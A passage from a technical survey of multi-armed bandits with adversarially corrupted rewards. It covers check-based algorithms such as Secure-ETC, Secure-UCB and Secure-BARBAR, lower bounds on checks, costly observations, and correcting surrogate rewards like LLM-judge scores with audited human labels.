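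*Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) reports that, even without an attacker, the best explore-then-commit strategy for two Gaussian arms has at least twice the regret of kl-UCB, a refined version of UCB. According to *Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification* (2023), a later method that explores and commits twice removes this factor over very long runs but performed much worse than ordinary UCB in experiments.

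The number of checks is a bigger problem when the gap between the two arms is small. If the gap were below about 0.03, the elimination rule would usually not finish within 100,000 rounds, so Secure-ETC would check every reward. If a cap on checks prevents this, no learner can fully recover ordinary regret for every possible gap.

### Secure-UCB

Rangi and colleagues also designed Secure-UCB, an algorithm without a separate exploration phase. Checks are harder to add to UCB because it updates its averages after every play, so a false reward in any round can affect later choices. Leaving unchecked rewards out of the averages while still counting those plays would not work, since an arm's margin would shrink without any new information about the arm. The learner must also decide when to stop checking. This depends on the gap, which it has to estimate as it goes, using only clean rewards.

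Secure-UCB starts by playing and checking every arm once. In each later round it does the following:

1. It plays the arm with the highest sum of average reward and margin, where the margin is √(400·ln T/n). The average and n include only checked plays.
2. It computes a cautious estimate g of the smallest gap. To do this, it puts a narrower margin of √(3·ln T/n) around each average, finds the arm with the highest lower limit, and subtracts the highest upper limit among the other arms. If the result is negative, g is 0.
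3. If n is at most 1,200·ln T/g² for the chosen arm, it checks the reward and updates the arm's average and n. Otherwise it does not check and updates nothing.

The constants ensure that the learner stops checking only when it is playing the best arm. With high probability, every clean average is within half a margin of the true mean. An inferior arm can then have the highest sum only if its gap is at most one and a half times its margin, so n is at most 900·ln T/Δ(a)². The estimate g is almost never higher than the smallest gap Δ, so the learner keeps checking an arm until n exceeds a threshold of at least 1,200·ln T/Δ². An inferior arm stops having the highest sum before n gets that large, because its gap Δ(a) is at least Δ.

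An unchecked round changes none of the averages or margins, so the same arm has the highest sum in the next round and the learner again does not check it. In effect, Secure-UCB also commits to one arm, but it does so when it stops checking.

Its regret and number of checks are of the same order as Secure-ETC's, but with much larger constants. For arms A and B, the learner would need about 1.4 million clean rewards from an arm before it could stop checking, so over 100,000 rounds it would check every reward. Its wide margins would also make it play arm B about 34,500 times, for a regret of about 3,450. Secure-ETC is the better choice at this scale, with about 9,800 checks and a regret of about 490.

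### Why order log T checks are necessary

Rangi and colleagues show that no learner can restore ordinary regret with a number of checks of smaller order. They consider an attacker that reports 0 for every unchecked reward. The unchecked rewards are then the same whichever arm is best, so the learner can learn only from its checks. Its chance of choosing the wrong arm falls no faster than exponentially with the number of checks, and it faces that chance in each of T rounds.

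The argument is easiest to follow with two arms. In one world, arm A has mean 0.6 and arm B has mean 0.5. In the other, the means are swapped. Suppose the learner makes at most m checks, and let KL be the KL divergence between the two reward distributions, which is about 0.02 here. In any round, the learner's probabilities of playing the inferior arm in the two worlds add up to at least ½·exp(−m·KL). Each such play loses Δ, so in at least one of the worlds the learner's expected regret is at least

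(ΔT/4)·exp(−m·KL)

To keep its regret down to R in both worlds, the learner therefore needs

m ≥ ln(ΔT/(4R))/KL

If R is of order log T, the right-hand side grows like log T/KL. For means near 1/2, KL is about 2Δ², so the bound grows like log T/Δ², as does the number of checks that Secure-ETC makes. With arms A and B, a regret of 79 requires at least about 170 checks in total. The learner that knows the gap reached this regret with about 1,380 checks, so there is some room to improve the constants.

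The paper's theorem covers any number of arms, with KL now the smallest divergence between any two of them. If a learner makes fewer than (log T)^(1−α)/KL checks for some α between 0 and 1, then for large T the attacker can force its regret to at least order (log T)^β, for any chosen β above 1. A second version limits only the expected number of checks.

The lower bound relies on an attacker that makes unchecked rewards useless. If those rewards still contain information about the true ones, a learner that uses them as surrogates may need fewer checks.

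### When several learners share their rewards

Learners that face the same arms can divide the work of exploring and checking them, but they may also pass false rewards to each other. Liu, Li and Li (2021), in *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, first studied this problem without checks. If C is the total corruption across N learners, their algorithm's total regret from corruption is of order NC, and they proved that total regret of order C is unavoidable.

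Later algorithms removed the factor N. In *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the learners explore independently and send each other their total reward from each arm at the end of every epoch. If every learner can play every arm, corruption adds only order C to their combined regret. If some learners can play only some of the arms, as when online shops in different countries sell different products, corruption adds order NC/M, where M is the smallest number of learners with access to any one arm. Hu and Chen's version of BARBAT for cooperating learners also has a combined corruption term of order C when every learner can play every arm. All three algorithms assume a weak attacker.

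*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) adds checks and allows a strong attacker. Each reward is a list of scores, such as speed, reliability and energy use, which a fixed formula combines into one value. The paper's main claim is that the damage from a given amount of corruption depends on what the learners send each other.

Shi defines "effective corruption" by counting each false reward once for every separate estimate that includes it. If the N learners broadcast individual rewards and each adds them all to its own data, a false reward enters N estimates and the effective corruption is NC. If they send totals and share one joint average, or only recommend arms to each other, it remains C. The regret bound is of order √(KNT) plus the effective corruption, up to logarithms. To set the margins in this algorithm, the learners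 must know the amount of corruption affecting each arm.

However, the extra factor of N may come from this way of counting. Suppose ten learners each contribute 100 rewards from arm A, and the attacker changes 50 of the 1,000 rewards from 1 to 0. The average falls by 0.05 whether each learner computes it from the 1,000 individual rewards or from the ten learners' totals. A learner that uses the same rule in both cases therefore makes the same choices.

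Shi gives a proof that regret of order NC is unavoidable when learners share individual rewards, but the attacker in the proof may use expected total corruption of up to NC/8. If the attacker's budget is C, the argument gives a loss of order C only. In simulations with 5, 10 and 20 learners, regret from corruption rose roughly in proportion to N. This may be because the algorithm widens its margins in proportion to the effective corruption, which makes the learners explore more. Sharing individual rewards would clearly be harmful if learners also forwarded the rewards they received, because the same false reward could then enter one average several times.

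### Certificates built from checks

If learners only recommend arms, they do not spread false rewards, but a learner that corruption has misled will recommend the wrong arm. Shi therefore allows a learner to attach a certificate, which is a confidence interval for the arm's true value based only on checks. With a single score per reward, its half-width is

√(ln(2KNT/δ)/(2n))

where n is the whole team's number of checks of that arm and δ is the allowed error. The learners broadcast each clean reward they obtain, so they all compute the same intervals. When one arm's lower limit is at least as high as every other arm's upper limit, the whole team commits to that arm. The attacker cannot influence this decision because it has no access to the checked rewards.

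As in Secure-ETC, the team is certain to reach a decision once every half-width is at most a quarter of the smallest gap Δ, provided that the intervals are correct. With the checks divided equally among the K arms, this takes a total of

8K·ln(2KNT/δ)/Δ²

checks. With several scores per reward, their number also appears inside the logarithm, and the count increases if the combined value is very sensitive to changes in the scores.

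The number of learners affects this total only through the logarithm, so cooperation greatly reduces the number of checks each learner makes. With arms A and B, 100,000 rounds and a 1% error, a single learner needs about 28,000 checks by this formula. Ten learners need about 31,700 between them, or 3,170 each. In a typical run they would need about a quarter of that, because the intervals usually separate sooner.

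Shi bounds the team's regret by the loss from the checks plus the regret its coordination method would have on clean rewards. This bound does not depend on C, even if the attacker changes every unchecked reward. But the argument has a gap, because learners may also make unchecked plays before they commit. Those plays can depend on false rewards, so the learners may lose more than they would with clean rewards.

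The team can avoid this problem by checking every reward until it commits to an arm. With ten learners choosing between arms A and B, exploration would then add at most about 1,600 to their combined regret. If all ten trusted the corrupted rewards and settled on arm B, they would lose 100,000.

Shi also simulated teams with 20 arms, five scores per reward and corruption proportional to the total number of plays. Without certificates, false rewards could still mislead the learners, and their regret was high even with a moderate number of checks. With certificates, regret fell sharply once the number of checks passed the threshold, and the team committed to the best arm soon afterwards.

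## What if clean rewards are capped or must be paid for?

Secure-ETC restores ordinary regret because it can keep checking until it has identified the best arm. A learner limited to B checks in total may have to commit before then. The cap does little harm when the gap is large, but when the gap is small, B checks may not be enough to find the best arm.

### The worst case with B checks

Rangi and colleagues proved that an attacker with unlimited corruption can force expected regret of at least order

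T√(K/B)

on any learner that makes at most B checks, provided that B is at least K. When B equals T, this is √(KT), the ordinary worst-case rate. With fewer checks it is √(T/B) times higher, so full recovery in the worst case takes a number of checks proportional to T.

In the proof, one arm chosen at random has mean 1/2 + e and all the others have mean 1/2. The attacker replaces every unchecked reward with a fair coin toss. Unchecked rewards then look the same whichever arm is best, so the learner can find the good arm only by checking it. Detecting a bias of e takes on the order of 1/e² checks of that arm. Since any arm could be the good one, it gets only about B/K checks on average, which is too few if e is √(K/B)/4. The learner therefore plays the good arm only slightly more often than it would if all the arms were identical, and it loses e in a constant share of the T rounds.

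A learner can match this bound by ignoring all unchecked rewards. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple method for learners that can see only B rewards. The learner runs an ordinary bandit algorithm for B rounds and observes every reward. In each later round, it plays an arm drawn at random from its first B choices. A good algorithm loses order √(KB) over the first B rounds, or √(K/B) per round. The later rounds have the same average loss, so the total is of order T√(K/B). An attacker cannot affect this result if all B rewards are clean.

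### Why log T checks can still be enough

For given gaps, order log T checks restore ordinary regret. The worst-case bound is much higher because it fixes the number of checks and then uses the gap that does the most harm. With two arms whose means are near 1/2, both results follow from the lower bound in the previous section. In at least one of two worlds, a learner with B checks loses at least

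(ΔT/4)·exp(−2BΔ²)

If Δ is fixed, the exponential shrinks quickly as B grows, and on the order of (log T)/Δ² checks are enough to cancel the factor T. If Δ can shrink as B grows, the expression is largest at Δ = 1/(2√B), where it equals about 0.076·T/√B.

Suppose a learner has 1,360 checks, uses 680 on each of two arms, and commits to the arm with the higher average. The table gives its approximate regret over 100,000 rounds for different gaps.

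| Gap | Chance of choosing the wrong arm | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 70 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 195 |
| 0.02 | 23% | 470 |
| 0.01 | 36% | 360 |
| 0.001 | 49% | 50 |

The regret is highest at a gap of about 0.02, where the learner often chooses wrongly and each mistake still adds noticeably to the regret. At a gap of 0.001, the learner is almost guessing, but a wrong guess adds only about 100 to the regret over the whole run.

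### When each check counts as a loss

Now suppose the learner can make any number of checks, but each one adds 1 to its loss. Leaving out constants and the number of arms, its worst-case total is

B + T/√B

The derivative with respect to B is 1 − T/(2B^(3/2)), which is zero at B = (T/2)^(2/3), where the total is about 1.9·T^(2/3). For 100,000 rounds, the best number of checks is about 1,360. The checks add 1,360 and the remaining regret is about 2,710, so the total is about 4,070. Making half or twice as many checks would raise the total by less than 15%.

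These figures ignore constants. If the learner divides its checks equally between two arms and then commits to one, its worst-case regret is closer to 0.17·T/√B, so the best number of checks is about 420 and the total is about 1,250.

Rangi and colleagues proved that no learner can achieve a worst-case total of smaller order than T^(2/3). The corresponding rate in an ordinary bandit is √T, because telling apart two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² samples, and each sample loses at most Δ. A check adds 1 to the total however small Δ is, so 1/Δ² checks add 1/Δ². Guessing without checking can lose up to ΔT. These two amounts are equal when Δ is T^(−1/3), or about 0.022 for 100,000 rounds, and both are then T^(2/3).

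If the gap is fixed, the total still grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. For arms A and B, the learner that is given the gap makes about 1,380 checks and loses at most 79. If the run were a thousand times longer, it would need only twice as many checks, while the worst-case total of 4,070 would grow a hundredfold.

*Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification* (Harding and Kandasamy, 2025) finds a similar threshold for one-off decisions. In the paper's example, a firm pays c each time it shows an advertisement to a focus group, then chooses one version to use. It wants to minimize the cost of testing plus the gap between the best version and its choice. With two versions and noise of standard deviation σ, testing is worthwhile only if the gap between them is above order (σ²c)^(1/3). A firm that knew the gap was smaller should guess without testing. Since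 the firm does not know the gap, the paper's algorithm limits the number of tests and then picks the version with the higher average, even if the difference could be due to chance. If the choice applies to T rounds, a check costs 1/T when averaged over those rounds, and setting c to 1/T gives the T^(−1/3) threshold again.

### Secure-BARBAR

A learner that ignores unchecked rewards has regret of order T√(K/B) even if the attacker hardly does anything. When the total corruption C is small, unchecked rewards are still useful. Rangi and colleagues designed Secure-BARBAR, a version of BARBAR with checks, to use both kinds of reward without knowing C. It plans its plays, draws arms at random and updates the estimated gaps exactly as BARBAR does, but adds these steps:

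1. Before the first epoch, the learner allots B/K checks to each arm, rounded down.
2. Whenever it draws an arm that has checks left, it uses one on the reward. Otherwise it records the observed reward, which may be false.
3. At the end of each epoch, it computes each arm's average from that epoch's checked and unchecked rewards together. If it checked every play of an arm in this epoch, it keeps that arm's average.
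4. Otherwise it compares the average with the arm's clean average, which uses only checked rewards. If the two differ by more than g/16 + w, where g is the arm's estimated gap from the previous epoch, it moves the epoch's average towards the clean one until they differ by exactly that amount.

The margin for noise in the clean average is

w = √(ln(2/β)/(2n))

where n is the number of checks allotted to each arm and β is the allowed chance of error.

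Suppose the learner has 1,360 checks, β is 1%, and arm B's estimated gap is 0.1. Then w is about 0.062. If arm B's clean average is 0.5 and corruption raises its average in the current epoch to 0.7, the learner uses 0.57 instead. Arm A, with an average of 0.6, still looks better. With only 200 checks, w would be 0.163 and the learner would use 0.67, so arm B would look better.

Two limits therefore apply to the error from corruption in each epoch. A weak attacker that spends C_m units of corruption in epoch m moves an average by at most about 2C_m/N, as in BARBAR, where N is the number of rounds in the epoch. Step 4 also keeps this error below about 2w, however much corruption the attacker uses. An error in one epoch adds regret of up to about the error times N for each inferior arm, mostly in the next epoch. Summed over all epochs, the limit of 2C_m/N adds regret of order C, and the limit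 of 2w adds regret of order wT. Since w is of order √(K/B), the regret is of order

K·min{C, T√(K/B)} + Σ log² T/Δ(a)

up to further logarithms. The learner gets the smaller of the two values even though it does not know C. Without checks, regret of order C is unavoidable, so checks improve on what is otherwise possible once C is large enough. For large C, the bound is still K times higher than the lower bound.

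The proof also includes a regret term of up to B for an initial phase in which the learner checks every play. The theorem omits this term, and the pseudocode has no separate phase, since the learner checks its first plays of each arm. Each of these plays adds only its arm's gap to the regret, so together they add exactly B times the average gap.

Secure-BARBAR has the same very large constants as BARBAR, so over 100,000 rounds its regret for arms A and B would also be about 5,000, regardless of the results of the checks. Explore-then-commit with 1,360 checks would have a regret of only about 70.

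### Strong attackers

The theorem covers only weak attackers. The limit of 2w also holds against a strong attacker because it depends only on the checks, but the limit of 2C_m/N relies on the attacker not knowing which arm the learner will draw.

Rangi and colleagues say a learner that knows C can achieve regret of order min{C, T/√B} against strong attackers, up to logarithmic factors, by adding clean averages in the same way to the phased elimination algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues. They only sketch the argument. They leave the case of unknown C open, because the corresponding algorithm without checks has a penalty of order C² and they see no efficient way to add checks to it.

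Later work has addressed parts of this question. Wang and colleagues proved that a learner with clean regret of order √T cannot avoid the C² penalty without checks, so any improvement would have to come from the checks. Shi's certificates work against strong attackers and do not depend on C, but they need enough checks to separate the arms. Neither result gives a bound that falls with C when corruption is small and with B when it is large.

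### Bandits that pay to see rewards

Another group of papers studies learners that see a reward only if they request or pay for it. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the basic model, in which the learner collects every reward but must pay a fixed cost to see its size. For example, a company might pay people to judge a chatbot's answers.

In these models, the learner sees no reward in a round it doesn't pay for, whereas in a corrupted bandit it sees a possibly false reward in a round it doesn't check. This difference doesn't matter in the worst case against an unlimited attacker, because the attacker can make unchecked rewards useless and the learner can ignore them. Both problems therefore have the T√(K/B) and T^(2/3) rates. When corruption is limited, a learner can do better by using the unchecked rewards, as Secure-BARBAR does.

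Efroni and colleagues put a hard cap on the number of observed rewards. They proved a lower bound of T√(K/B)/140, or T/140 if B is less than K, and showed that it holds even if the learner only has to respect the cap on average. Their budget may also arrive gradually, which changes the rate:

| How the budget arrives | Order of worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| B observations at the start | T√(K/B) |
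| One observation every N rounds | √(KTN) |
| t^p observations by round t, for p between 0 and 1 | √K·T^(1−p/2) |
| B observations, all in the last B rounds | T, if B is much smaller than T |

With one observation every ten rounds, for example, worst-case regret is only about three times as high as when every reward is visible.

Observing a reward whenever the budget allows works well in an ordinary bandit, but it can fail if an adversary chooses the situations the learner faces. Suppose a website has two types of visitor, and the learner's budget grows by 1 in a random half of the rounds. The adversary sends a type 1 visitor whenever the budget grows and a type 2 visitor otherwise. The learner spends its whole budget on type 1 and learns nothing about type 2, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

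Efroni and colleagues solve this with confidence-budget matching. The learner requests a reward only if its confidence interval for the chosen arm is wider than a threshold proportional to √(K/B(t)), where B(t) is the total budget so far. In an ordinary bandit, the learner therefore observes an arm until that arm has used about B(t)/K of the budget, ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner stops observing type 1 once its estimates for that type are accurate enough, which leaves part of the budget for type 2. The rule matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

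If two arms share the highest mean, the learner may also use up its entire budget comparing them, because it can never be sure that neither is slightly better. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proved that problems with one best arm have different lower bounds from problems with several, which is not the case when rewards are free. Its algorithm, BuFALU, avoids wasting observations when there is a single best arm.

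### A price for each observation

In Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues' *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023), there is no cap, but every observed reward costs c, which is added to the regret. They proved that the worst-case total is at least of order c^(1/3)·T^(2/3). Their simplest algorithm runs UCB or a similar method, pays for the first n rewards, and then continues without new data. If the underlying method loses at most H√n in n rounds, the total is at most

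cn + TH/√n

Apart from the constants, this is the same calculation as for B + T/√B, and the best n is (TH/(2c))^(2/3). For methods with H of order √K, the total is of order (cK)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

The rate depends on whether the gap is above about (c/T)^(1/3), where paying to identify the best arm is worthwhile, or below it, where guessing is cheaper. For arms A and B, with a gap of 0.1 and T = 100,000 rounds, the gap equals this threshold when c is 100, ignoring constants.

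Tucker and colleagues also gave an algorithm that stops paying once it has identified the best arm or can show that any remaining gap is too small to matter. In simulations with two arms, removing the second condition greatly increased the total when the gap was small but made little difference when it was large. On data from Yahoo's front page, they tested another rule, which buys an observation only if doing so would lower a bound on future regret by more than the price. This rule did as well as a linear model fitted to all the available data at no cost.

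Gong and Zhang (2026), in *The Cost of Information*, study adversarial contextual bandits in which the learner pays to observe the actions it selects. They find that even a small price raises the order of worst-case regret. In a similar setting with linear rewards, *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) gives a regret bound with a term of order (cKd)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), where c is the price per observation, K the number of actions, d the number of features describing each situation, and T the number of rounds. This term is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

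Gong and Zhang also found that free observations improve the rate only above a critical number. A smaller number reduces the total cost without changing its order.

The formula B + T/√B shows why this can happen in a simple bandit. Suppose a learner over T = 100,000 rounds gets 1,000 free checks and pays 1 for each further check. The best number of checks is still about 1,360, so the learner buys 360. Its payments plus regret fall from about 4,070 to 3,070, but only because 1,000 checks are now free; the regret is unchanged. With 10,000 free checks, the learner buys none and its regret falls to about 1,000. The learner therefore improves on the T^(2/3) rate only if the number of free checks grows faster than T^(2/3).

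### Different prices for different arms

Some rewards cost more to observe than others. An expert may need much longer to judge a mathematical derivation than a short factual answer. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, let the price c(a) depend on the arm. For a finite number of unrelated arms, they proved that the best possible worst-case total is of order

(Σ c(a))^(1/3)·T^(2/3)

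up to logarithms. For given gaps and a single best arm, the total grows only as log T multiplied by

Σ (Δ(a) + c(a))/Δ(a)² + c(a*)/Δ²

where the sum covers the inferior arms, a* is the best arm and Δ is the smallest gap. The last term is the price of confirming that the best arm really is best. Their guarantee for given gaps applies once T exceeds order Σ c(a)/Δ³, up to logarithms. If every observation costs the same, this is the threshold of (c/T)^(1/3) again, apart from the number of arms. For arms A and B at a price of 1, it comes to 2,000 rounds before constants and logarithms, which make it considerably larger.

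When similar arms have similar rewards, the learner can avoid paying for some expensive observations by observing cheaper arms nearby. In one simulation, Schur and colleagues placed the expensive arms where a few observations were enough to learn their values. As the highest price rose, the total for their worst-case algorithm barely changed, while the other methods' totals increased.

They also proved that explore-then-commit is as good as any other strategy when unpaid rounds give no information. Any learner can move all its paid rounds to the start without changing what it observes. It can then pick one of its planned unpaid choices at random and repeat that arm for the rest of the run, with the same expected regret. When rewards are free, kl-UCB does better than explore-then-commit. The proof does not apply to corrupted bandits in which unchecked rewards contain information, because a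 learner that commits to one arm and ignores those rewards may miss evidence that it chose wrongly.

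## Can corrupted rewards reduce the number of clean rewards needed?

Corrupted rewards can reduce the number of clean rewards a learner needs, as long as they still contain some information about the true rewards. The learner can use corrupted rewards to predict the true ones without assuming they are accurate, because it can use clean rewards to measure the average error of its predictions. The size of the reduction depends on how good the predictions are.

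### The corrected estimate

Suppose the learner plays an arm and sees a surrogate, which may be the corrupted reward itself. From this it computes a prediction h of the true reward Y, and then checks the reward with probability ρ. Let Q be 1 if it makes the check and 0 if it does not. The corrected estimate for the round is

h + (Q/ρ)(Y − h)

The estimate is the prediction h in an unchecked round. In a checked round, the learner adds the prediction's error, multiplied by 1/ρ to account for similar rounds it did not check.

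Suppose arm B is played 1,000 times and corruption raises its observed mean from 0.5 to 0.7. The learner sees 700 rewards of 1, of which 200 are false. It uses the observed reward as h and checks a random 10% of rounds, which uncovers about 20 of the false rewards. Each of these subtracts 10 from the total, so the total falls from 700 to about 500 and the average to about 0.5, the true mean.

To prove that the estimate is unbiased, rewrite it as

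Y + (Q/ρ − 1)(Y − h)

The learner fixes h and ρ, then draws Q at random, independently of Y. Q equals ρ on average, so the first bracket averages 0 whatever Y and h are. The corrected estimate therefore has the same mean as Y, even if h is a poor prediction. But the learner must know ρ exactly, and ρ must be above 0 wherever h could be wrong.

The same form gives the variance. The first bracket has variance 1/ρ − 1, so the variance of the estimate is

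Var(Y) + E[(1/ρ − 1)(Y − h)²]

The first term is the noise that would remain if the learner checked every reward. The second term comes from leaving some rewards unchecked, and is small if the predictions are good or the checks are frequent. Bad predictions increase the variance but do not introduce bias.

### How many checks this saves

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this variance into a sample size. The setting is an evaluation in which an LLM judge (a large language model that scores text) has rated every item, and human experts review a random sample. Let r be the correlation between predicted and true rewards, and let n₀ be the number of clean rewards that would give the desired precision on their own. With N surrogates, the learner needs

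n₀(1 − r²)/(1 − r²n₀/N)

checks for the same precision. As N grows, this falls towards n₀(1 − r²) and no further. With a correlation of 0.8, the 1,200 checks per arm that a learner needs to tell arm A from arm B fall to about 430.

A bandit learner usually has to play an arm to get a surrogate for it. The table shows what this means for arms A and B.

| Plays of each arm | Checks per arm | Regret from playing arm B |
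|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 120 |
| 2,400 | 635 | 240 |
| 12,000 | 462 | 1,200 |
| No limit | 432 | No limit |

Doubling the number of plays saves about 1,130 checks across both arms and adds 120 to the regret, which is worthwhile if avoiding a check is worth one unit of reward. Going from 2,400 to 12,000 plays saves only about 350 more checks and adds 960 to the regret. The full saving is therefore realistic only when surrogates are available without playing, for example when an LLM judge can score existing answers.

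Collecting more surrogate ratings does little to reduce the number of human reviews needed if the two are weakly correlated. In one of Kim's examples, 100 human reviews would be enough without a judge. Doubling the number of judge ratings from 200 to 400 lowers the number of reviews needed from 33 to 25 if r², the squared correlation between judge ratings and human reviews, is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if it is 0.1. The correlation has to be estimated in a pilot study, so the reliability of the planned saving depends on the pilot.

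### When the surrogate's errors change

The correction works because the surrogate's errors are the same, on average, in checked and unchecked rounds. Random checks guarantee this as long as nobody can tell in advance which rounds the learner will check.

An attacker that can tell which rounds will be checked breaks the method. Suppose arm B's true mean is 0.5 and the learner checks 10% of its rewards. The attacker reports the true reward in those rounds and reports 1 in all the others. The checks find no errors, so the correction is 0 and the learner estimates arm B's mean at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The attacker does not need inside information if the schedule is predictable. If a learner measures the surrogate's bias in its first 1,000 rounds and subtracts it for the rest of the run, an attacker can deceive it by waiting until round 1,001 to start corrupting rewards. The learner should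 instead spread its checks over the run and wait until each observed reward arrives before deciding at random whether to check it.

Unpredictable checks keep the estimate unbiased against any attacker, but they do not guarantee that corrupted rewards reduce the number of checks needed. If an attacker reports 0 for every reward, as in the lower bound on checks, the learner needs as many checks as it would without the reports. If the attacker reports the opposite of each true reward and the learner uses these reports as h, every prediction is off by 1 and the learner needs about four times that number. It can avoid this by fitting h to past checks instead of using the reports directly, although the attacker may then change its behaviour.

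If the checks come from a separate set of cases, the learner must assume that the errors carry over. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that it matters which feature of the errors stays the same. They consider a judge that marks answers as correct or incorrect. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that it marks correct, q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it marks incorrect, and p the share of all answers that it marks correct. The true share of correct answers is then

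(p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Arm B's corruption leaves every true 1 unchanged and turns 40% of true 0s into 1s, so q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 0.6. The formula recovers arm B's true mean of 0.5 from its observed mean of 0.7. If the same corruption affects a new arm with a true mean of 0.6, its observed mean is 0.76, and the formula correctly recovers 0.6. Subtracting arm B's bias of 0.2 would give 0.56, which is too low because the new arm has fewer 0s for corruption to change.

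Lee and colleagues found that other common corrections can become biased in this way when the human-labelled cases differ from the cases being scored. Their own formula still requires the two error rates to stay the same. A judge that favours long answers would have different error rates for a wordy chatbot and a concise one, so the learner would need separate checks for each.

### Surrogates that exist before the learner plays

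In *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) study a learner that starts with a pool of surrogate rewards for each arm. An online shop, for instance, might use customer profiles to predict purchases. Each time the learner plays an arm, it sees both the surrogate and the true reward. Checks are not limited, so the aim is to identify the best arm in fewer plays.

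For each arm, the learner computes

average true reward − λ × (average surrogate in these plays − average surrogate in the pool)

A constant bias in the surrogate cancels because it enters both surrogate averages. The difference between those averages still indicates whether the arm was lucky in the cases it got. Suppose a website has shown a new headline to 100 visitors. A model predicts that 55% of them will click, while its average prediction for all visitors is 50%. The model may be badly wrong about the overall click rate, but its predictions suggest that these visitors click more than most, so the learner lowers the headline's average. The model can help even if its prediction for each visitor is the same for every headline.

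The learner estimates λ from the plays in which it sees both the surrogate and the true reward. If the two are unrelated, λ is close to 0 and the learner's estimate is close to the ordinary average.

The resulting algorithm, MLA-UCB, is a version of UCB that uses this average with a narrower margin. For Gaussian rewards with variance σ², Ji and colleagues proved that the leading term of its regret is

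Σ 2Δ(a)·log T / log(1 + Δ(a)²/(σ²(1 − r²)))

where the variance and correlation r may differ between arms. They also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm that does well on every problem of this kind can improve on it over long runs. For small gaps, the regret is roughly proportional to 1 − r², like the number of checks above. With two Gaussian arms that have the means of A and B and a variance of 0.25, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the leading term over 100,000 rounds from about 59 to 22. The learner does not need to know the surrogate's bias, its correlation with the true reward or any of the variances.

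The method needs the surrogates in the pool to have the same distribution as those that arrive during play. Ji and colleagues point out that this becomes less plausible as the pool grows, but a pool of order (log T)^(4/3) per arm is enough. They extend the result to non-Gaussian rewards by assuming that each choice applies to a large batch of people. Their conditions require batches of at least 140,000 people each over 100,000 rounds. The method seems to work with much smaller batches. It had lower regret than UCB in simulations with non-Gaussian surrogates and in tests on choosing language models and recommending videos.

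### Deciding on a check after seeing the surrogate

So far the chance of a check has been the same in every round. A learner that sees the surrogate first can do better by checking the rewards it is least sure of. Let τ be the typical size of the prediction error given everything the learner has seen in the round (the square root of the average of (Y − h)²). The part of the variance that depends on the checks is E[τ²/ρ]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

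E[τ²/ρ]·E[ρ] ≥ (E[τ])²

with equality when ρ is proportional to τ. For a given average number of checks, the learner should therefore check each reward with a probability proportional to its typical error.

For arm B, an observed 0 is always correct and an observed 1 is correct five times out of seven. The table shows how many checks of arm B give the same precision as 1,200 clean rewards, if the learner has many more plays than checks.

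| How the learner uses arm B's observed rewards | Checks |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | 1,200 |
| Predicts the observed reward and checks at random | 960 |
| Predicts 0 after a 0 and 5/7 after a 1, and checks at random | 690 |
| Makes the same predictions but checks only ones | 480 |

In the last row, the learner assumes that corruption never turns a one into a zero. It never checks a zero, so it could not detect an error in this assumption. Practical methods therefore check with at least a minimum probability in every round.

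*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind to estimate a single average, such as how often people prefer one chatbot's answers. The method learns the typical errors from earlier checks. Its confidence intervals hold however inaccurate the judges are, because the learner sets the chance of each check itself. The learner may stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative tested.

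### The Audited Surrogate Bandit

When the best choice depends on context, some true rewards are not worth checking even if they are very uncertain. If every policy still in contention recommends the same arm for a patient, the patient's outcome does not help the learner choose between policies. The Audited Surrogate Bandit of Lee and Kosorok takes both considerations into account. It has K arms, a list of N policies and exactly B checks. In each round the learner does the following:

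1. It sees the context and draws an arm. The probability p of each arm is the total weight of the policies that recommend it, apart from a little extra exploration.
2. It computes the decision relevance of this arm, which is the largest value of |I − p|/p over all policies, where I is 1 if the policy recommends the arm and 0 if not. It sets a provisional chance of a check in proportion to this value.
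3. It sees the surrogate and adjusts this chance in proportion to the estimated typical error, keeping the average over possible surrogates unchanged.
4. It draws the check, computes the corrected estimate and updates the weight of every policy.

If all policies recommend the same arm, that arm's relevance is 0. If one of two arms has a probability of 99%, its relevance is 1 and the other arm's is 99, so the learner is far more likely to check an outcome of the less probable arm.

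Lee and Kosorok proved that, with high probability, the regret relative to the best policy on the list is at most of order

√(KT log N)·(1 + √(T/B))

up to further logarithms. The bound holds even if the predictions and estimated errors are wrong. When B is much smaller than T, it becomes T√(K log N/B), which grows with T and B just like the regret of a learner that ignores unchecked rewards. They also proved that no learner can avoid the factor √(T/B) in the worst case, since the surrogate may be useless.

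In a favourable case, the surrogate can improve the rate itself. Lee and Kosorok give an example with two arms, in which the surrogate is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, whichever arm the learner plays. When it is 0, both arms pay 1/2. When it is 1, the better arm pays 1 and the other pays 0. The learner can therefore use the surrogate to tell when checking the clean reward would reveal the better arm, even though the surrogate alone never does.

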